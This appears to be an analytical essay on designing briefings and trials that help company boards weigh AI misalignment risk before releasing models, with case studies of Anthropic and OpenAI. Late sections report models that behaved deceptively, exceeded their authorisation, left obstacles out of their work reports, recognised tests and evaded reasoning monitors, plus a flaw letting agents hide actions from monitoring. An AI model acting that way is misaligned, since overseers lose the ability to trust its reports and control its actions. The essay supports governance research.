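Because both briefings contain the same facts, this trial could show only whether arranging them around a decision helps. To test the choice of facts as well, the team would need a third group that reads a briefing written in the usual way.

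Messages should be judged by the choices directors make, because people's beliefs can change without changing their plans. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) gave German tax advisers expert estimates of how much of their firms' work software could do. Advisers who saw estimates for all four occupations in the study raised their own estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points on average, but advisers who received estimates did not change their hiring or firing plans.

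Each director could read eight short cases and decide whether to delay or go ahead, with each answer right in four of them. In a case where delay is right, the stakes might be high and the model might have passed only published tests. In a case where going ahead is right, the model might only draft internal memos, or it might have been tested on real customer requests that it could not tell from live ones. Specialists with differing views on misalignment should judge the cases beforehand, and the team should drop any case if they can't agree on the right answer.

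Including both kinds of case keeps a frightening message from looking like a good one. Let *h* be the share of delay cases in which directors choose to delay, and *f* the share of go-ahead cases in which they also delay. Their score is the average share of correct choices,

(*h* + 1 − *f*) ÷ 2.

Suppose that after the ordinary briefing, directors delay in 50% of the cases where they should and 20% of those where they shouldn't, which gives them a score of 65%. A message that makes them more cautious about everything might raise these shares to 70% and 40%, which would leave the score at 65%. If the message raised only the first share to 70%, the score would be 75%.

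### How many directors the trial needs

With 100 participants, the team can estimate a single proportion to within about 10 percentage points. If 50 of 100 directors get a case right, the true share could plausibly be from 40% to 60%. A comparison between two groups is less precise because both shares are uncertain.

| Directors in each group | Margin on one group's share | Margin on the difference | Difference the trial has an 80% chance of detecting |
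|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | ±20 points | 28 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points | 20 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±7 points | 10 points |

If the team has only 100 directors and splits them into two groups, it will probably detect only a very large improvement. It would then learn very little about the message from a result of "no significant difference."

These figures assume that each director makes one choice. Scoring each director on eight choices would make the comparison much more precise. If directors' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, two groups of 50 would give a margin of error of about 8 points on the difference between the averages, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 11 points. A trial with 100 directors is therefore worth running, but only to compare overall scores, because it would still be too small to show which kinds of case the message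 helps with.

The team could also limit its trial to directors who hold the false belief that a pass settles the matter. If only 40% of directors hold it, a message that improves their choices by 25 points will raise the average for all directors by just 10. In one registered experiment, *Firms' Reactions to Information about Workers' AI Acceptance*, managers first answer a survey about their beliefs, and three to four weeks later the researchers give corrective information to a random subset of them. The same design would let the team survey directors and invite back only those who hold the false belief. To detect a 25-point improvement on a single case, it would need about 60 of them in each group, or 120 in total, which it could find by surveying 300 directors. A trial of all directors would need nearly 800 to detect the 10-point average improvement.

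Even 300 directors may be hard to find. For Just Capital's *Wave 2 AI Report* (2026), an expert network supplied 103 corporate leaders, but 84 were top executives, and the other 19 included senior managers as well as board members. Brüll and colleagues got 1,736 usable responses from more than 80,000 email addresses, or about 2%. At that rate, the team would have to invite about 14,000 directors to get 300 responses.

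Adding the trial to a survey that directors already answer may be easier. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) added a trial to a Bank of Italy survey of around 3,000 firms, giving half of them accurate information about how many competitors had adopted AI and robotics. A directors' association could do something similar in its annual survey.

Three months later, the directors would decide on eight new cases, because boards often vote long after a briefing and a message that works only on the day is of limited use. Some directors will not come back. Kestin and Soares matched answers from only about half of their audience, even on a single evening. If 30 of every 100 directors drop out, the margin of error on one group's share grows from 10 points to 12. It would be worse if directors left because they disagreed with the message and it annoyed them, since the remaining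 answers would make it look better than it is. The team should compare the first scores of the directors who left with the first scores of those who stayed.

Individual scores also can't show how a board would vote. Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse (2025) note in *Where Are We On Cyber?* that little is known, even in cybersecurity, about how boards decide once they have the information. To study that, the team would have to give the message to whole boards and let them discuss the cases. Such a trial would need many more people, because ten directors who discuss a case and vote as a board produce one result instead of ten.

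Before the study starts, the team should publish which results would count against the message. If directors who read it score no better than those who read the ordinary briefing, and the margin of error is small enough to rule out a meaningful difference, companies can keep their current briefing. If directors who read the message delay more often in both kinds of case, the writers should go back to the interviews before anyone uses it with a real board.

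## When better understanding does not change the decision

A director can understand why a model might mislead its testers and still vote to release it because a rival is about to launch, her pay depends on sales, investors are impatient, or she thinks the risk is worth taking. The most serious objection to using the mental models approach on boards is that, if most directors are like her, correcting their misunderstandings would rarely change their decisions.

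Earlier findings partly support the objection. The German tax advisers who received expert estimates changed their beliefs about automation but not their hiring plans. Behaviour can also change without a gain in knowledge, as in the first video trial, where young women reported some safer behaviour without learning more than the control groups.

### What each explanation predicts

Take again the director deciding whether to delay a release for $20 million of tests that would halve the risk of a $1 billion loss. Her threshold is 4% and she now puts the risk at 6%, so she should vote to delay. The table shows how she, or an executive in her place, could still end up releasing the model. (All the figures are invented.)

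| Explanation | Example | Threshold for delay | What should change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | She still puts the risk at 1% | 4% | Learning why tests miss things |
| Competition | Delay also loses $60 million in sales to a rival | 16% | The rival agreeing to wait |
| Investors | The company is worth $300 million, so shareholders cannot lose more than that | 13% | A law that makes the company insure against the whole loss |
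| Pay | An executive loses a $500,000 bonus by delaying, and $2 million if the harm occurs | 50% | A bonus that does not depend on the launch date |
| Different values | She counts $50 million in benefits that customers would miss during the delay | 14% | None of these changes |

The vote is the same in every row, so researchers can't work out from a record of votes which explanation is right. They could learn more by adding a few fictional cases to the trial with directors, changing one feature at a time, and asking for an estimate of the risk as well as a choice. For example, half the directors could read that the main rival has promised to wait. If both halves give the same estimate but the directors who didn't read about the promise choose to release more often, competition is affecting the decision. A director whose values differ should give the same answer about a company in which she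 has no stake as about her own, and be able to say what she is weighing.

Another, less honest possibility is motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion that suits them and then find reasons for it. The cost of a delay does not affect whether a model is dangerous, so if directors give lower estimates of the danger when delay is expensive, they are probably adjusting their estimates to justify the vote they prefer.

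Several explanations can be true at once. For example, a director might put the risk at 1% and delay the model's release only if she thought the risk was above 16%. Learning about the tests would raise her estimate to 6%, but she would still release the model. If she learned nothing but the rival agreed to wait, her threshold would fall to 4%, and she would still release it because her estimate would be 1%. She would delay only if both things changed. Researchers who corrected only her belief and saw no effect could therefore wrongly conclude that the belief didn't matter.

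Fictional cases are least useful for studying how pay affects decisions, because participants don't stand to lose real money. Researchers could compare executives whose bonuses depend on AI with those whose bonuses do not, but the two groups may differ in other ways, including how much they know about AI.

### Does knowledge make people agree?

The best-known evidence that knowledge may not help comes from research on climate change. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 US adults. Participants rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, answered questions on basic science and solved 14 mathematical word problems. Those with higher scores were slightly less concerned about climate change, with correlations of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for skill with numbers. If people were unconcerned because they did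 not understand the science, those with higher scores should have been more concerned.

Values made a much bigger difference. People who favoured clear social ranks and disliked collective interference rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while those with egalitarian and communal values rated it at 7.4. Higher scores on the combined science and number test went with slightly more concern in the egalitarian group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less in the other group (−0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among the people who scored best. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern for nuclear power.

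People may have a personal interest in agreeing with those around them. An oil refinery worker who worries aloud about the climate may lose friends at work, but his opinion won't measurably affect the climate. People who reason well may be better at finding arguments for their group's position.

The survey measured people's existing knowledge and concern without changing what anyone knew, so it does not show that explaining things is useless, although the result is often read that way. The correlation of −0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in concern within that group, so test scores barely predicted concern. Kahan and colleagues call their explanation provisional and ask for experiments to test it. Their questions were also about general science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. A person could answer all of them correctly and still think that spray cans cause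 global warming. The mental models approach tries to correct specific mistakes like that one, and the survey did not test the effect of doing so.

Later research is consistent with both views. The National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) reports that, once researchers account for people's backgrounds and values, general scientific knowledge has a weak positive link with attitudes to science, no link, or a negative one. It also cites a 2015 experiment by van der Linden and colleagues, in which people who learned how strongly climate scientists agree became more likely to acknowledge that agreement. So a message could correct a specific belief even on a divisive subject, but it was unclear whether the correction also changed people's attitudes or the policies they supported.

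Directors should have a stronger incentive than the people in these studies to form accurate beliefs. One citizen's view of the climate has almost no practical effect, but one vote in ten on a board can decide whether a company releases a model, so a director has more to lose from a mistaken belief. But directors also depend on one another's goodwill, and many own shares. Both could bias their judgment. AI specialists in industry already worry less about catastrophic risks than safety researchers do. This is consistent with motivated reasoning, but people may also choose jobs that suit the views they already have.

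Kahan and colleagues recommend using communicators from varied backgrounds, so that accepting the evidence does not feel like siding with an opposing group. For a board, the message might come from a former chief executive who has rushed some products and delayed others, rather than from the head of safety.

### Informing or persuading

By the standards of the mental models approach, a message can be good even if a director who understands the risk votes to release. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that risk communication exists "to inform decisions, not manipulate them". They add that communicators who stick to informing are harder to accuse of spinning the facts. That matters inside a company too, because a board may stop listening to its safety team if it thinks the team will ask for a delay whatever the tests show.

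Issues in Science and Technology later published a reply from a researcher at Harvard's school of public health in *The Limits of Science Communication?* (2023). The researcher accepts that the approach probably works when scientists can meet their audience, but doubts that it can reach the general public on global problems such as climate change. The researcher adds that many people start with biased mental models and look for information that confirms them.

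The first point hardly applies to boards, which are small enough to interview. The second is the problem of motivated reasoning again. But the reply also judges success differently from Morgan and Fischhoff. It calls climate denial harmful partly because denial makes people resist climate policy, so a message that left people well informed but still opposed to the policy would have failed. Morgan and Fischhoff would count that message as a success if those people could choose well by their own values.

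Their standard is easier to defend for homeowners than for boards, because much of the loss from a board's decision may fall on people who had no say in it. In the example, delay is worthwhile above 4% if the board counts everyone's losses, but only above 13% if it counts just what shareholders can lose. The message should show both figures. A board that still chooses release at 6% then knows who could bear the losses, and further explanation is unlikely to help. Protecting outsiders would require a liability rule that makes the company pay for their losses, or a regulator that can stop the release.

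To check that they are informing directors rather than persuading them, writers can ask whether they would keep a sentence that made directors more willing to release. The draft message in the previous section includes the downsides of waiting and the possibility that releasing now is right, both of which a writer set on a delay would cut.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, by Tech Trenches, recounts Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. The company removed that promise on 24 February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, describes the new policy as having nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases. Both accounts are by critics of the company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense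 to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

Ignorance is a poor explanation for this. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company told investors its models could resist shutdown and its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Like other company disclosures, the filing is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, already understands misalignment. In September he warned that AI could within six to 12 months be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

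Kaplan's reason is competition, which implies that Anthropic would slow down if its rivals did. In the September essay, Amodei asks the industry to coordinate its pace, which is consistent with that. The share filing is also consistent with it, as thezvi reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. On that reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. However, a company that didn't want to slow down could safely make the same offer if it expected rivals to refuse, so we can't tell whether Anthropic means it unless a rival accepts.

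Investors may also have played a part. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it dropped the pledge, though the timing does not show that investors asked for the change. Its later commitments would make a long pause expensive. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, puts Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which the company cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a pause in training, but its revenue depends on how much customers use them, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out. If customers left for a rival's newer model, Anthropic's computing bills would stay about the same.

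Anthropic's unusual structure could in principle help separate these explanations. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect most of the board and is run by people with no financial interest in the company. If investor pressure is the cause, directors chosen by the trust should be more willing than the others to vote for delay, whereas if competition is the cause, both groups may vote much the same way. Outsiders would need to see the votes to check this.

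### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It says the accompanying security work had a "great cost", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but has not given a figure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI paused again in September after a research model got onto the internet, and resumed 11 days later. Neither pause shows what the company would do if safety required it to stop for a year.

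In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and exceeded its authorisation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves "a trade-off" and that the model had fallen short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what kind of work it had done.

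OpenAI faced the same rivals before and after those tests, so competition does not always outweigh what a company learns. But the tests gave OpenAI new information about one model, whereas a mental models message would correct a mistaken idea of how misalignment works.

The company's incentives were changing at the same time. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into several other organisations' systems, and that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. A company that cared only about lawsuits might have held the model back too. OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem by shelving the model, because it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

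OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months later and days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's own safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

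One of Jain's two reasons for dropping GPT-6.1 was how the model reported its work. The new model may still have been much better than the one OpenAI shelved, and the company says it has expanded its monitoring for misalignment. But OpenAI may instead have lowered its standard as a rival prepared to go public. A comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't settle this. If OpenAI had published the required score before running the tests, outsiders could see whether the standard had changed. In September OpenAI promised to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", but the company can still decide what is acceptable after it has seen the results.

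Both companies employ many people who study misalignment, so they are a poor guide to a bank or manufacturer whose directors may never have heard of it. Ignorance is a more plausible problem there, and the incentives against acting on better knowledge are weaker. Requiring a person to approve large refunds, for example, costs far less than delaying a frontier model. The mental models approach probably has its best chance with companies like banks and manufacturers, even though the stakes of any single decision are lower.

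### A board votes as a group

Even if a message changes what each director thinks, the board's decision may not change. Suppose nine directors decide by majority vote, and a message raises each one's chance of favouring delay from 40% to 60%. If they decide independently, the chance that the board delays rises from 27% to 73%. If they all follow the chair, it rises only from 40% to 60%, and it does not rise at all if the message convinces everyone except the chair.

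The best remedy is to interview every director separately, then ask each for a private vote on a fictional case before the board discusses it. If seven of nine directors privately prefer delay and the board then chooses release, a clearer briefing is unlikely to help. The chair could instead ask for written votes before anyone speaks, or appoint a director to argue the other side.

Confidentiality is harder to protect when all the interviewees sit on the same board. If nine directors know one another well, the chair may recognise one of them from a phrase, so researchers should leave out quotations and report only how many directors held each belief. Nine 45-minute interviews also take nearly seven hours of directors' time, which a company will probably grant only before a major decision.

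Researchers should also check whether the board actually makes the decision. At Anthropic, a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and thezvi reads the filing as saying that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A study that interviewed only directors could miss some of the people with the most power.

### Who writes the message

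The people who know most about a company's models usually work for it. An engineer with shares may play down a danger, and a safety team whose budget depends on the board's concern may play it up, both without writing anything false. A product manager who puts the cost of delay at $80 million instead of $20 million raises the threshold from 4% to 16% without mentioning safety. The finance department should therefore check the cost of delay as carefully as specialists check the claims about the model.

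The most obvious remedy is to have outsiders write the message, and some evidence suggests they notice what insiders miss. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An outside author may also struggle to verify what the company says, since the company controls what outsiders see.

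Outsiders also have interests. A consultancy may want another contract, and a campaign group may want a particular answer. The National Academies report that scientists can improve the public's view of their integrity by disclosing their funding and conflicts of interest. Disclosure does not, however, make a text more accurate.

It would be better if a board committee, not management, chose and paid the outside author. Company staff would check the draft for errors but could not delete anything, and where they disagreed with the author, the directors would read both versions. The front page would show who wrote the message, who paid for it, and whether anyone involved owns company shares.
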